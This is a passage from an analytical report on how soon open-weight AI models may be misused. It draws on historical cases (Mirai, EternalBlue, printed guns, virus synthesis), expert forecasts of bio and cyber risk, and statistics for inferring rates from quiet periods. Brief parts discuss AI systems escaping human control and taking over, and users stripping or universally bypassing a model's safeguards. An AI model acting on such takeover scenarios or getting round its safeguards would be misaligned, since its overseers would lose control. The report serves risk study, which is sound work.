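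A better explanation for the timing is that the early guns were bad. The Liberator fired one shot at a time, and fully printed guns were fragile. Hobbyists spent years improving the designs, and the best-known result, the semi-automatic FGC-9, came out in March 2020 with detailed instructions. The sharp rise in cases began the following year. The delay was therefore about a year from the first good design, and most of the wait since 2013 was the time it took to develop one. Even then, printing a gun still took considerable time and effort, according to GNET, a network that studies extremists' use of technology.

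### Published virus research

In 2002 a team in New York State reported that it had made poliovirus from the virus's known genetic sequence. In 2005 US researchers reported reconstructing the 1918 pandemic influenza virus. A Canadian group published its synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox, in January 2018. Critics warned each time that the work could help terrorists. Nobody has publicly documented an attack that drew on any of the three papers.

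There are several good explanations for this. Someone who wants to make a virus from a published paper still needs a laboratory, materials and practical skill. Most people are vaccinated against polio, and horsepox is not known to be a serious danger to humans. An attacker also can't sell an epidemic or choose who catches the disease. Any of these could be enough to keep the number of attacks near zero, so we can't tell from the record which one matters most.

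### What separates the fast cases from the slow ones

| Publication | Date | First well-documented harm afterwards | Delay at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirai source code | 30 September 2016 | Attack on Dyn, 21 October 2016 | 21 days |
| EternalBlue exploit | 14 April 2017 | Secret cryptocurrency mining, by 2 May 2017 | 18 days |
| Liberator gun files | 5 May 2013 | Killing of Brian Thompson, December 2024 | 11 years 7 months |
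| Poliovirus synthesis | 2002 | None known in 24 years | – |
| 1918 influenza virus | 2005 | None known in 21 years | – |
| Horsepox synthesis | January 2018 | None known in almost 9 years | – |

Harm came fastest when the published material worked without modification and nobody had to make anything physical. This was true of Mirai and EternalBlue, and of Stable Diffusion, which people misused within two days. The Liberator files were also complete, but they were instructions for making a poor weapon.

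How soon misuse follows a release depends more on how many people can turn the files into a working weapon or attack than on how many people obtain them. The Liberator, a printed gun, was downloaded more than 100,000 times but led to very few known crimes for years, while WannaCry took only one capable group. With software, the number of people who can carry out an attack grows quickly because the first person to build a working tool can share it.

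Existing defences seem to limit how far the harm spreads more than how soon it starts. EternalBlue's first users needed only some victims who hadn't updated, and many hadn't. Widespread vaccination against a disease is much harder to get around, because an attacker can't find unvaccinated people by searching the internet.

A new tool also has to offer users some advantage over what they already have. Mining cryptocurrency on other people's computers pays immediately. An American criminal can usually get an ordinary gun, which is more reliable than a printed one. Printed guns are more useful where gun laws are strict, or to someone who fears that a legal purchase would alert the police, a motive that *Printing Terror* found among right-wing extremists.

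Six cases are too few to measure the effect of each feature separately, especially because the features tend to occur together. The two hacking tools were ready to use, needed no materials and offered a quick reward, while the virus papers had none of these features. Only the printed guns had some of them but not others.

### How a model differs

An open-weight model takes more work to use in an attack than EternalBlue, which was a working exploit on the day it leaked. Epoch AI's researchers needed weeks and a lot of money to produce attacks on Firefox with GLM-5.3. This is a reason to expect the first serious harm from a model to take longer than 18 days. But EternalBlue exploited one set of flaws, and an organisation that installed Microsoft's fix was safe from it. Someone with a capable model can look for another flaw after each repair, so the harm may also last longer.

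A model can also become more useful after its release, as printed guns did. Hobbyists took about seven years to get from the Liberator to the FGC-9, partly because they had to build and fire each version. People who improve the tools around a model can test a change in minutes and share it the same day. A weak model could therefore become useful much faster than printed guns did.

Models also supply some of the skill that earlier users lacked. Makers of printed guns got help from manuals and forums, and at least one extremist used a leading forum for advice on his guns and explosives, according to GNET. A model can give such advice privately and adapt it to the person's mistakes. The delays in the earlier cases therefore overstate the likely delay for AI to the extent that a shortage of advice caused them. They remain relevant where the obstacle was equipment, materials or practice, and the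 laboratory trials with beginners suggest that these obstacles are still large.

Misuse of a model is also much harder to trace than Mirai was. Mirai's scanning traffic had an accidental quirk that almost no other traffic shared, so Antonakakis and colleagues could recognise it among billions of signals. The delay between release and documented misuse would probably be longer for a model, even if attackers were as quick to use it as they were with Mirai.

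### Why famous cases mislead

People remember Mirai and EternalBlue because of the damage that followed. Suppose hackers publish 100 tools. Eighty never cause notable harm, 15 cause it after a year or more, and five cause it within a month. If only those five become famous, someone who studies the famous cases will expect harm within a month of the next release, even though the chance is one in 20. The slow cases are also easier to miss, because a crime committed with two-year-old code looks like any other crime.

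The leak that contained EternalBlue, the Shadow Brokers' fifth, shows the problem on a small scale. It included 12 Windows exploits, according to Computerworld's *Experts contend Microsoft canceled Feb. updates to patch NSA exploits*. Almost everyone who uses the Shadow Brokers as a warning measures only the time from that leak to WannaCry. Both hacking tools had also been shown to work or been made by professionals before they became public, so their short delays leave out development time.

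Printed guns and the virus papers, by contrast, became famous because people were alarmed when they came out. GLM-5.3 is famous for the same reason, so they are the fairer comparison in this respect. But these cases can mislead too, because a sceptic looking for examples of exaggerated warnings will choose the ones where little happened. A sound estimate would need a list of everything comparable published in a given period, drawn up without knowing the outcomes, and a record of what happened after each item was published, including the items nobody used.

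## Expert forecasts of misuse

Most estimates of future misuse rest on expert judgement, because there is no full list of dangerous publications and what followed each one. In 2025, experts thought that capable models could make a large human-caused epidemic about five times as likely, though still improbable in any one year. Where their predictions can be checked, forecasters expected models to pass tests later than they did, and overestimated how much models would help beginners in a laboratory.

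### The 2025 survey on epidemics

The main source is *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a study from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, how likely humans were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put the chance at 0.3%.

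Participants then gave new estimates for thirteen scenarios, each assuming a different advance in AI by early 2026. The median expert's estimate rose to 1.5% on the assumption that a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

The survey tested safeguards with a different scenario, in which AI enables half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% in that scenario, and at 0.4% if two measures were in force. Under the first, suppliers of synthetic DNA would have to screen their customers and orders. Under the second, developers would have to keep the leading models closed and protect them against attempts to get around their refusals.

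The 0.4% figure therefore applies only if nobody can download a leading model. A country that requires DNA screening but can't stop open releases has only one of the two measures, and the combined figure doesn't show how much of the reduction screening alone would provide.

The virology condition has already been met. Most participants expected that to happen after 2030, but FRI and SecureBio found that OpenAI's closed o3 matched the top team in April 2025, within months of the survey. Open-weight models have probably reached that level since, because several did better than o3 on similar virology questions in Reflection's tests.

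This doesn't mean the yearly risk is now 1.5%. Someone who expects an advance after 2030 but is asked to imagine it in 2026 will picture AI in general moving very fast, and some of the added risk in their forecast may come from that broader progress. The test may also have been a weaker sign of danger than the experts assumed. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* says that such tests arguably miss the physical obstacles that sceptics consider most important.

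### Forecasts of the laboratory trial

FRI later compared this kind of judgement with a result. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report 77 people's predictions for Active Site's trial with beginners, made before the results were in. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the group with models to complete the main tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%.

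The 17 virologists were furthest off, with median forecasts of 30% success without a model and 40% with one. Perhaps they have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. The superforecasters came closest, at 8% and 16%, but they still expected models to double the success rate. The groups were small, so chance could explain some of the difference between them, but not why all three guessed too high.

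The same people also estimated the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Their median was again 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference. Of the 65 people who gave a second estimate after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their figure, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%.

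That is a small change, given that the result surprised most of them. One good reason is that the trial studied beginners, while the forecast covered everyone, including trained scientists and states. The forecast also covered laboratory accidents, which aren't misuse, so even a perfect forecast would overstate the risk from deliberate attacks.

If a future trial found a larger effect, with 25% of people succeeding with models and only 5% without, the forecasters' median estimate of the risk would rise to 0.7%. For a repeat of the trial in 2026, they predicted a success rate of 7% with models, and half of them gave figures between 6% and 7.5%. One trial cannot justify such close agreement, because four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 13%. The forecasters had also seen each other's forecasts by then, which can produce agreement without adding knowledge.

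### From a yearly chance to expected deaths

People compare a small chance of a huge disaster with other harms by multiplying the disaster's probability by its size. A 1% chance of a million deaths is 10,000 expected deaths, even though the most likely number of deaths is zero.

GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates how much AI could increase the risk from lone attackers. If AI raised the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. This would add 12,000 expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion in damage.

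In mid-2025, an AI safety researcher reached a much higher figure specifically for open-weight models. The estimate covers models that can significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a biological weapon. The researcher estimated around 100,000 more expected deaths a year if such models are open than if they are all closed and well protected, with a lot of uncertainty.

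Most of that total comes from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which the researcher took to have killed about 30 million people. Open release would raise the yearly chance of one by "somewhat more" than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points gives only 30,000 expected deaths. Reaching 100,000 requires an increase of about 0.33 points, or some allowance for worse pandemics.

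The researcher then valued each life at $1 million to $10 million, which gives yearly damages of $100 billion to $1 trillion. This range reflects only the different values placed on a life. Including uncertainty about the number of deaths would make it far wider.

| Estimate | Added chance per year | Deaths per event | Added expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRI survey, virology condition | 1.2 points | More than 100,000 | More than 1,200 |
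| GovAI, lone attackers | 0.85 points | About 1.4 million (implied) | 12,000 |
| Safety researcher, open weights | About 0.33 points (implied) | 30 million | 100,000 |

The estimates assume different abilities and different attackers, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. Still, the estimate with the most expected deaths has the smallest rise in probability. If the safety researcher had used GovAI's implied 1.4 million deaths per event and changed nothing else, expected deaths would drop from 100,000 to about 4,700 a year, and damages would drop to between $5 billion and $47 billion. The deadliness of a typical attack therefore matters at least as much as its probability, and there is even less evidence about it.

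### Why the higher estimate didn't lead to opposition

The researcher thought that economic benefits alone were unlikely to justify such a release, but advised people worried about AI takeover not to campaign against it, though the researcher wouldn't campaign for it either. This was because the researcher saw a larger danger in AI systems escaping human control and taking over. The researcher put the chance of this at roughly 30%, with perhaps 20% of humanity dying from it and other causes. Open weights let outsiders retrain a model and examine its inner workings, which helps research on keeping AI under control. They also show the public what AI can do.

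A 20% chance that all eight billion people die amounts to 1.6 billion expected deaths. Open releases would need to reduce that number by one part in 16,000 to offset 100,000 deaths in a year. Anyone who accepts the 20% estimate will reach much the same conclusion whether biological attacks kill 5,000 people or 100,000, as long as open releases reduce the larger danger at all.

The last condition is the weakest part of the argument. The researcher admitted that open weights could also speed up AI development, which would increase the danger. One critic replied that safety researchers had mostly worked with small open models and barely used the largest ones. The small models, the critic said, could stay open at much less risk. If the critic is right, much of the benefit doesn't require releasing the dangerous models.

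The researcher expected open releases to become harmful on balance once models could make AI research progress about 1.5 times as fast, or copy and sustain themselves without human help. The case against release would also be much stronger, in the researcher's view, if models could help design new biological weapons. In the meantime, the researcher advised developers to leave virology out of the training data and support DNA screening.

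### Alexander's expectation of small disasters first

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, is also neutral on open weights, but for political reasons. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), he argues that governments dislike preparing for disasters and overreact once one has begun. He predicts that criminals will use open models to do billions of dollars of damage, people will panic, and governments will ban such models long before the internet collapses. He thinks campaigning for a ban beforehand would use up political goodwill and fail.

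He applies the same reasoning to biology. Most bioterrorists are incompetent, and the median attack by a non-state group in Wikipedia's list killed no one. AI will make bioterrorists twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so the first AI-assisted attack might kill two people instead of one, which would be enough to make governments act.

Alexander himself raises the strongest objection, which is that attacks are so rare and AI improves so quickly that nobody may attempt one between the time AI makes attacks twice as deadly and the time it makes them a thousand times as deadly. If serious attempts happen once every five years on average and that interval lasts two years, there is about a 67% chance of no attempt, and so no warning. He replies that AI will probably make attempts more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone will alarm people in time.

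The reply about hacking is reasonable, but it depends on investigators tracing an attack to an open model, which they have rarely managed to do. A bigger problem is that a ban would come too late if the model used in the first small attack could also support a large one. His argument works best if each new danger requires a new model, but the jump from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 came from further training alone, which is a reason to doubt that assumption.

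### Hacking forecasts that assumed open weights

In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) asked directly about models released openly without safeguards. A worm is malware that spreads from machine to machine by itself, like WannaCry. Halstead and Righetti think the main obstacle is obtaining an "elite exploit", which needs no action by the user, gives the attacker deep control and works on very widely used software.

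Halstead and Righetti worked with FRI to survey cybersecurity experts and superforecasters between July 2025 and January 2026. They asked participants to suppose that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to build an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. Under that assumption, the median estimated chance of a worm doing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and expected damage from all such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. Only 17 to 21 people answered each round, and Halstead and Righetti present the figures as rough orders of magnitude.

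Participants also considered the effect of giving defenders a four-month head start before the weights came out. The median participant thought this would reduce the risk, but several doubted that four months was enough to find and repair so many flaws. A similar head start later occurred by accident between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3.

No worm on that scale was publicly known by early December 2026. The conditional forecast can't be scored on this, because its condition required the ability to exist by the end of 2025, when models were still poor at building exploits. Participants had expected the ability around 2029 to 2032, depending on the group and the round. Halstead and Righetti now call those dates conservative and say they can't rule out that an open model at the level of Mythos would qualify.

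### The sceptics

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), Peppin and colleagues reviewed research on whether AI increases biological risk and found it immature and often speculative. They argued that a confident answer needs a sound account of how the harm would happen and a reliable way to test it. The evidence has improved since, mainly through Active Site's trial, which supported the sceptics' view of 2025 models. But Peppin and colleagues' criticism still applies to the totals above, because nobody has good data on how many people would attempt an attack or how many deaths an attack would cause.

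Some forecasters doubted that biology was the leading danger even before capable chatbots existed. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes a 2022 tournament in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts compared human-made threats. Both groups thought biology was less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause a global catastrophe or human extinction. Forecasts of such extreme outcomes are a poor guide to the risk of smaller attacks. An epidemic that killed 100,000 people, for example, would fall far below the threshold for a global catastrophe.

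### A yearly risk is not a date

If the risk of an epidemic were 1.5% every year, including the first, the average wait for one would be 67 years, but there would be a 14% chance of one within ten years. The FRI survey covered only 2028, so both figures assume that the risk in other years is similar.

The forecasts are also almost impossible to score because the events are so rare. If 2028 passes without an epidemic, someone who said 0.3% will score barely better than someone who said 1.5%, because both thought a year without one was over 98% likely. It would take about 190 such years to favour the lower forecast by ten to one.

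FRI came closer to asking for dates in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey conducted in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Both groups gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened at all, would come by 2031. Multiplying these probabilities gives a chance of roughly 16% to 18% by 2031. The chance of such an event from misuse of open-weight models must be lower, because the question also covered accidents and closed models, and errors in critical infrastructure were among the causes forecasters mentioned most.

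FRI now collects forecasts from AI models too. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the median forecast from four leading models was a 6% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2050, compared with the human experts' 2%. The individual models' forecasts ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The best models now match superforecasters on FRI's benchmark, but skill on questions with known answers may not carry over to unprecedented disasters.

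### Predictions that can be scored

| Prediction | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model matches the top virology team | After 2030 for most | April 2025 |
| Beginners with models who complete the laboratory tasks | 27% | 5.2% |
| Moderately skilled hackers can build elite exploits with AI | 2029 to 2032 | Unsettled, possibly already true |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI for 2026 | $25 billion to $31 billion | Not yet published |
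| US, UK or EU restricts an AI model's initial release on safety grounds | 25% by 2028, 50% by 2030 | Not yet settled |

AI models gained dangerous knowledge sooner than forecasters expected, but that knowledge helped beginners less than expected. Because these first two errors point in opposite directions, the forecasters' record doesn't show whether the estimates of 0.3% and 1.5% are too high or too low. It does suggest that forecasts of harm deserve less trust when they are based directly on test scores.

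The FBI figure will be the first test that involves real damage. Losses were nearly $21 billion in 2025, and experts expected $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress through 2030 was slow and $31 billion if it was rapid. A total near $31 billion would fit the faster scenario, but it couldn't show how much of the loss involved AI, let alone open weights. A forecast's outcome can also depend heavily on the question's wording. The June order that barred foreign nationals from Mythos came two days after the survey closed, but it didn't count for the release question because the model was already out.

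Many prominent warnings are too vague to score. In March 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic was telling officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks "much more likely in 2026", without giving a number or defining "large-scale". April's public warnings, Lambert's "more or less fine" and OpenAI's 2019 concern about GPT-2 were equally vague.

The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, is more careful and ends with nine falsifiable predictions. But they concern how the first major attack may occur, so most can probably be checked only after it happens.

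## Estimating the delay from few or no observed events

If three months pass after a release with no observed misuse, the model may have caused no harm, it may have caused harm that nobody has traced to it, or people may still be preparing to misuse it. A few simple calculations help distinguish these possibilities. Nobody has measured the inputs for open-weight models, so the rates, shares and preparation times in the examples are illustrative.

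### What silence rules out

The hazard rate is the expected number of harmful events per unit of time. If it stays at r events a year and the events are independent, the chance of no event in t years is e^(−rt), where e is about 2.718. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on loss of control over AI, uses a hazard rate of 0.01 a month as an example. Over a year this adds up to 0.12 expected events, so the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%.

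The average wait for an event is 1/r. *Black Swans in Astronomical Data* (Kipping, 2021) applies the same formula to rare signals from space and points out that quiet spells much longer than the average wait are improbable. At four events a year, the average wait is three months, and the chance of seeing no events is 37% over three months and 2% over a year.

A period with no observed events puts an upper limit on the event rate. At a rate of r, the chance of seeing no events in time t is e^(−rt). The usual cutoff for that chance is 5%, which gives rt ≈ 3 and a 95% upper limit of about 3/t. Three months without an event therefore rule out only rates above about 12 a year, or one a month. For a 99% limit, *The use of statistical methods for the search for new physics* (2011) replaces the 3 with 4.6, which raises the limit to about 18 a year. GLM-5.3's weights came out on 25 August, according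 to noze's *GLM-5.3*, and the 102 days from then to 5 December lower the 95% limit only to about 11 a year.

A limit of 12 is compatible with a rate of zero and shouldn't be read as an estimate of the rate. But seeing no events doesn't justify concluding that there is no risk, as Hanley and Lippman-Hand stressed in a 1983 paper cited in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026). The problem is familiar in medicine, where a new treatment may look perfectly safe because few people have had it.

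### Hidden events and late reports

The limit of 12 assumes that every event becomes public. For physics detectors, which also miss some events, *Upper Limits from Counting Experiments with Multiple Pipelines* (2009) writes the average number of detected events as the true number times the detector's efficiency, plus a background of false detections. For misuse, the detection share replaces the efficiency. If it is 0.3, a true rate of 40 events a year produces only 12 known cases a year, so three months with no known cases can't rule out true rates below 40 a year.

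A share of 0.3 may be optimistic. Someone has to notice the attack, realise that the attacker used a model, work out which one and publish the finding. If each of these four steps succeeds 74% of the time, the share is 0.3. If each succeeds half the time, the share is about 0.06 and the limit rises to 192.

Late reports weaken the evidence further. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a mean reporting delay of 170 days across 75 incidents with self-driving cars. If reports of misuse had the same mean delay and followed an exponential distribution, with many short delays and a few very long ones, only about 23% of the reports on a three-month period would be out by its end. With a detection share of 0.3 as well, the limit becomes about 177 events a year. A hidden break-in could easily take longer to come to light than a car crash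 on a public street.

When the plausible range is very wide, it may be better not to give a number. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, recommend abstaining when the range spans more than a factor of 100, as a range from one to 177 events a year does. They treat abstaining as a finding in its own right.

### Time that doesn't count

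If misuse takes at least m months to prepare, its absence during the first m months after release is not evidence, so only t − m of the t months observed count. With two months of preparation, three months without observed misuse provide one month of evidence, and the limit triples from 12 to 36. Three months without observed misuse provide no information about a project that takes nine months.

| Assumptions about three quiet months | 95% upper limit, events a year |
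|---|---|
| Every event reported at once, no preparation needed | 12 |
| 30% of events reported | 40 |
| 30% reported, after 170 days on average | 177 |
| Two months of preparation, every event reported | 36 |
| Two months of preparation, 30% reported | 120 |
| Nine months of preparation | None |

Because m differs between kinds of misuse, the same period without observed events can be fair evidence about fraud that takes an afternoon to set up but no evidence about a laboratory project.

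Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, include a minimum preparation time in their model of amateurs who try to cause large-scale harm. They count a project as an attempt only if a person with little experience and less than $30,000 spends more than two weeks on it. The yearly risk is the number of attempts, times the average chance of success given how long people persist, times the damage from each success. The uplift is this risk minus the risk in a world without the AI system.

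They then simulated a closed model whose safeguards suddenly fail because someone finds a universal way around them. With their example inputs, the risk took three months to pass the acceptable threshold, because people needed time to finish their attempts. Publishing a model's weights is similar, since users can remove the safeguards. Fairly few attempts might succeed in the first months, even as more people get closer to succeeding every week. The developer in the simulation could use those months to restrict access, but a developer that has published the weights can't.

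The simulation assumes that the failure of the safeguards doesn't change how many people make an attempt. That is doubtful for a release that makes headlines, and a rush of new attempts would shorten the three months.

### What a few known events establish

Known cases of misuse put a lower limit on the rate. Suppose investigators confirm three independent cases in a year. The true rate could be below three a year, because three cases may have been bad luck. The one-sided 95% lower limit is 0.82 a year, the rate at which there would be a 5% chance of three or more cases. The limit is 0.36 a year for two cases and 0.05 for one.

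Under-reporting doesn't make this lower limit too high, since unreported cases would only add to the true rate. If the three known cases are 30% of the total, the lower limit on the true rate rises to 2.7 a year. False attribution can make the limit too high. If one of the three cases turns out to be a research prototype, as PromptLock did, the limit drops from 0.82 to 0.36 a year. For this calculation, three attacks by one group in a single campaign are also closer to one event than to three.

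The count in a public incident database is not always a reliable lower bound on harm, although Mengesha and colleagues call it "a hard lower bound". In their own example, they searched for cases from 2025 in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found twelve full matches. Three of these were reports of safety tests, in which nobody was in distress, and another three were composite accounts based on material such as a company's statement about its users.

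Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, advise against counting the first event if the observation period starts with it. If an analyst starts observing a model on the day of an attack because of that attack, the data are certain to include at least one event. If the analyst records three attacks in total, only the later two are evidence about the rate.

### Many people, one short wait

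The first misuse can come very soon after a model's release even if almost everyone who might misuse it would take decades to do so. Suppose 1,000 people could misuse a model, and each would take 50 years on average. If they act independently and their chances stay constant, together they cause an average of 20 events a year, and the first comes after about 18 days on average. If the model were closed and only ten of them had access, the average wait for the first event would be five years.

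In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, Sotos (2017) used this reasoning to ask how long a civilisation might last when many of its members can end it. If each of E people has a yearly probability P of doing so, the median time until someone does is about 0.7/(E × P) years. For the 1,000 people above, with a P of 2%, the median is 13 days. This is below the average of 18 days because a few long waits pull the average up.

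Sotos found that almost 180,000 people had written at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, and used such counts as a rough guide to how many people might one day have the skill. If 10,000 people had the ability and each had a one-in-ten-million chance per year of using it, the chance that at least one had done so would reach 1% in about ten years. The result is equally sensitive to both numbers, but only the number of people has some basis in data.

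If everyone needs a minimum time to prepare, adding people cannot make the wait shorter than that minimum. Suppose 1,000 people start on release day, each needs at least six months to prepare, and each person's average wait of 50 years begins once they are ready. The first event then comes after six months and 18 days on average. With 10,000 people, it comes after six months and two days. Extra people shorten the wait much more if one of them can skip the preparation, for example because they have already built the tools.

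The assumption that people succeed or fail independently is also weak. At 20 events a year, the chance of three months without an event is only 0.7%. An observer who was sure that 1,000 people were capable would therefore have to doubt another assumption if three months passed with no observed event. Perhaps the model fails at a step that everyone needs, in which case adding people doesn't help, or perhaps the events are hidden. The calculation for many actors is most useful for this kind of check, because it shows that if many people could cause an event, a long period with none observed is hard to explain without a shared obstacle, long preparation or poor detection.

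### How far silence should change a belief

Bayesian updating takes into account what people had reason to believe beforehand, which upper limits leave out. Suppose one person expects a release to lead to four harmful events a year and another expects 0.2. Three months without a harmful event would have a 37% chance at the higher rate and a 95% chance at the lower, a likelihood ratio of about 0.39. After three such months, someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should give the higher one a 28% chance.

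| Quiet period | Likelihood ratio | Chance of the higher rate, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months, every event reported | 0.39 | 28% |
| 3 months, 30% reported | 0.75 | 43% |
| 3 months, 30% reported, two months of preparation | 0.91 | 48% |
| 12 months, 30% reported | 0.32 | 24% |
| 12 months, every event reported | 0.02 | 2% |

This quantifies the warning by Özcan and colleagues against treating a lack of catastrophes as evidence of safety. Abraham and colleagues similarly describe a category with no known incidents as "absence of evidence", not "evidence of absence". The table shows that a period with no observed events is always some evidence for the lower rate, but with realistic detection and preparation, three months without one should hardly change anyone's mind. With a detection share of 0.3 and no preparation, it would take about two years without an observed event to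 favour the lower rate by ten to one.

People who have no candidate rates in mind sometimes use Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of a success as (successes + 1)/(trials + 2). Sevilla and Erdil show that the answer depends on how one divides time into trials. After ten years without an earthquake, the rule gives a 67% chance of another decade without one if the decade counts as one trial, but 52% if each year does. Their own version doesn't depend on this choice. After a time T without an event, it gives a chance of 1/(1 + t/T) that a further time t will pass without one.

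After three quiet months, this formula gives a 50% chance of an event in the next three months and 80% in the next year. These figures are far too high for many dangers. Three months after the synthetic poliovirus paper was published in 2002, the formula would have given the same 80% chance of an attack based on it in the next year, but 24 years have now passed without a known one. The formula in effect adds one imaginary event to the record, so, as Sevilla and Erdil warn, it misleads when there is good reason to expect a long wait and the observation period has been short. Both conditions hold for a new open-weight model when the misuse takes long preparation. The formula becomes more useful as the record grows, and after 24 quiet years it gives a 4% chance of an event in the next year.

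### Rates that rise or fall

A constant rate is convenient but unlikely, because attackers build better tools around a model and defenders repair their software. When the rate changes, the accumulated hazard over the period replaces rt in the formula.

Suppose the rate starts at 0.5 events a year and doubles every six months as tools improve. The chance of an event is only 14% in the first three months, but 99% in the second year. An observer who expected the early quiet to continue would badly underestimate the risk. Suppose instead that the rate starts at one event a year and halves every six months as defences improve. There is then a 49% chance that no event ever happens, whereas at a constant rate an event would be certain eventually.

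Terrorist groups provide some evidence of acceleration. *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations* (2009) found that the time between a group's attacks tends to shrink as it gains experience, and that no group in the sample steadily slowed down. But the acceleration took years. Among groups that reached twelve attacks, the median time from the first to the twelfth was 4.4 years. Criminals with a language model could speed up faster because they can copy each other's tools, but defenders can copy each other's tools too.

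More people may also gain the ability over time. In Sotos's model, growth of 1% a year in the number of capable people shortens a median wait of 600 years to about 190. A rate estimated from the first quarter after a release therefore becomes unreliable within a year or two, and nobody knows whether it will be too high or too low.

### Small cases and the largest one

The estimates so far count every event equally, but most of the concern about open-weight models is over a few very large events. *Dark Speculation* (2025) uses a method from insurance, the compound Poisson process, which models how often events happen separately from how much damage each one does. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) combines the number of attackers, their chances of success and the damage per attack into an expected yearly loss.

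Expected loss is useful for comparing threats, but it doesn't show how visible they are. A hundred frauds at $1 million each cost $100 million a year. A 1% yearly chance of a $10 billion attack has the same expected cost. After ten years, there would be about 1,000 frauds and a 90% chance that the attack had not happened.

Whether small cases help predict large ones depends on how quickly cases become rarer as severity increases. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (2007) examined attacks worldwide since 1968 and found that the deadliest fit the same power law as smaller ones, with each tenfold increase in deaths making attacks rarer by the same factor. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2012) counted 994 attacks with at least ten deaths over 40 years. One of its calculations uses an exponent of 2.4, which makes attacks about 25 times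 rarer for each tenfold increase in deaths and gives a roughly 29% chance that at least one of the 994 would kill 3,000 or more people.

The chance would be 65% with a factor of 16 and 10% with a factor of 40. If the power law holds, nearly a thousand attacks are enough to estimate the factor fairly well. Twenty attacks would be too few, because factors of 16 and 40 would both fall within the ordinary margin of error. There are fewer than twenty documented cases of harm with open-weight language models, and investigators can seldom say how much damage each case caused.

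If deaths from AI misuse were distributed like deaths from terrorism, there would be thousands of attacks with at least ten deaths for each one with 3,000. Small disasters would then almost certainly come first, as Alexander expects. But phishing and making a virus require different abilities, so they probably don't belong to one distribution. We would learn very little about the chance of an epidemic even from a complete record of AI-assisted fraud.

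### Harm until the next model

The estimates so far cover all misuse of a model. Marginal risk includes only the harm that the release adds, and only until an equivalent model would have appeared anyway. Suppose there would be three harmful events a year without the release and five with it. If a rival would have published an equally capable model five months later, the release adds two events a year for five months, or 0.83 events in total, even if people go on using the first model for years.

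The length of this period depends on who else is about to publish. If a company released the weights of one of the best closed models, a reasonable first guess would be the four to five months that AISI measured on narrow hacking tasks. For GLM-5.3 the period was probably shorter, because the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro followed about ten weeks later. At a rate of two extra events a year, ten weeks gives about 0.4 extra events. This assumes that Moonshot would have published the same model on the same day even if Z.ai had not released GLM-5.3, which is hard to know.

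Added harm can also appear after the period ends. If an attack takes nine months to prepare and the release gives people a five-month head start, all the extra attacks will come at least nine months after the release, so anyone who stops counting when the rival model comes out at five months will miss them.

### Whom withholding delays

The same comparison can be made for each group of users. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models a developer that already has a dangerous but useful system and must choose among four policies. The developer can keep the model under controlled access, give selected defenders a copy before publishing the weights, publish the weights at once with safeguards, or publish them with minimal restrictions.

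If a developer withholds a model, sophisticated attackers can still get a substitute by stealing weights, copying a hosted model's behaviour or using a foreign release, and defenders can find substitutes too. Opportunistic attackers mostly act only when access is easy. In the baseline, sophisticated attackers take an average of 1.05 years to get an adequate substitute, and defenders take 1.43 years. The two waiting times are independent, and each has a constant hazard rate.

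Under these assumptions, if the model is withheld and sophisticated attackers find substitutes faster than defenders, the attackers will have the ability for longer. After one year, 61% of sophisticated attackers and 50% of defenders would have a substitute. Immediate release would have given access to the remaining 39% of sophisticated attackers and 50% of defenders, so it helps defenders more if the model is equally useful to both groups. However, it also gives access to nearly all the opportunistic attackers, who would have had no substitute, so the case for release has to account for them too.

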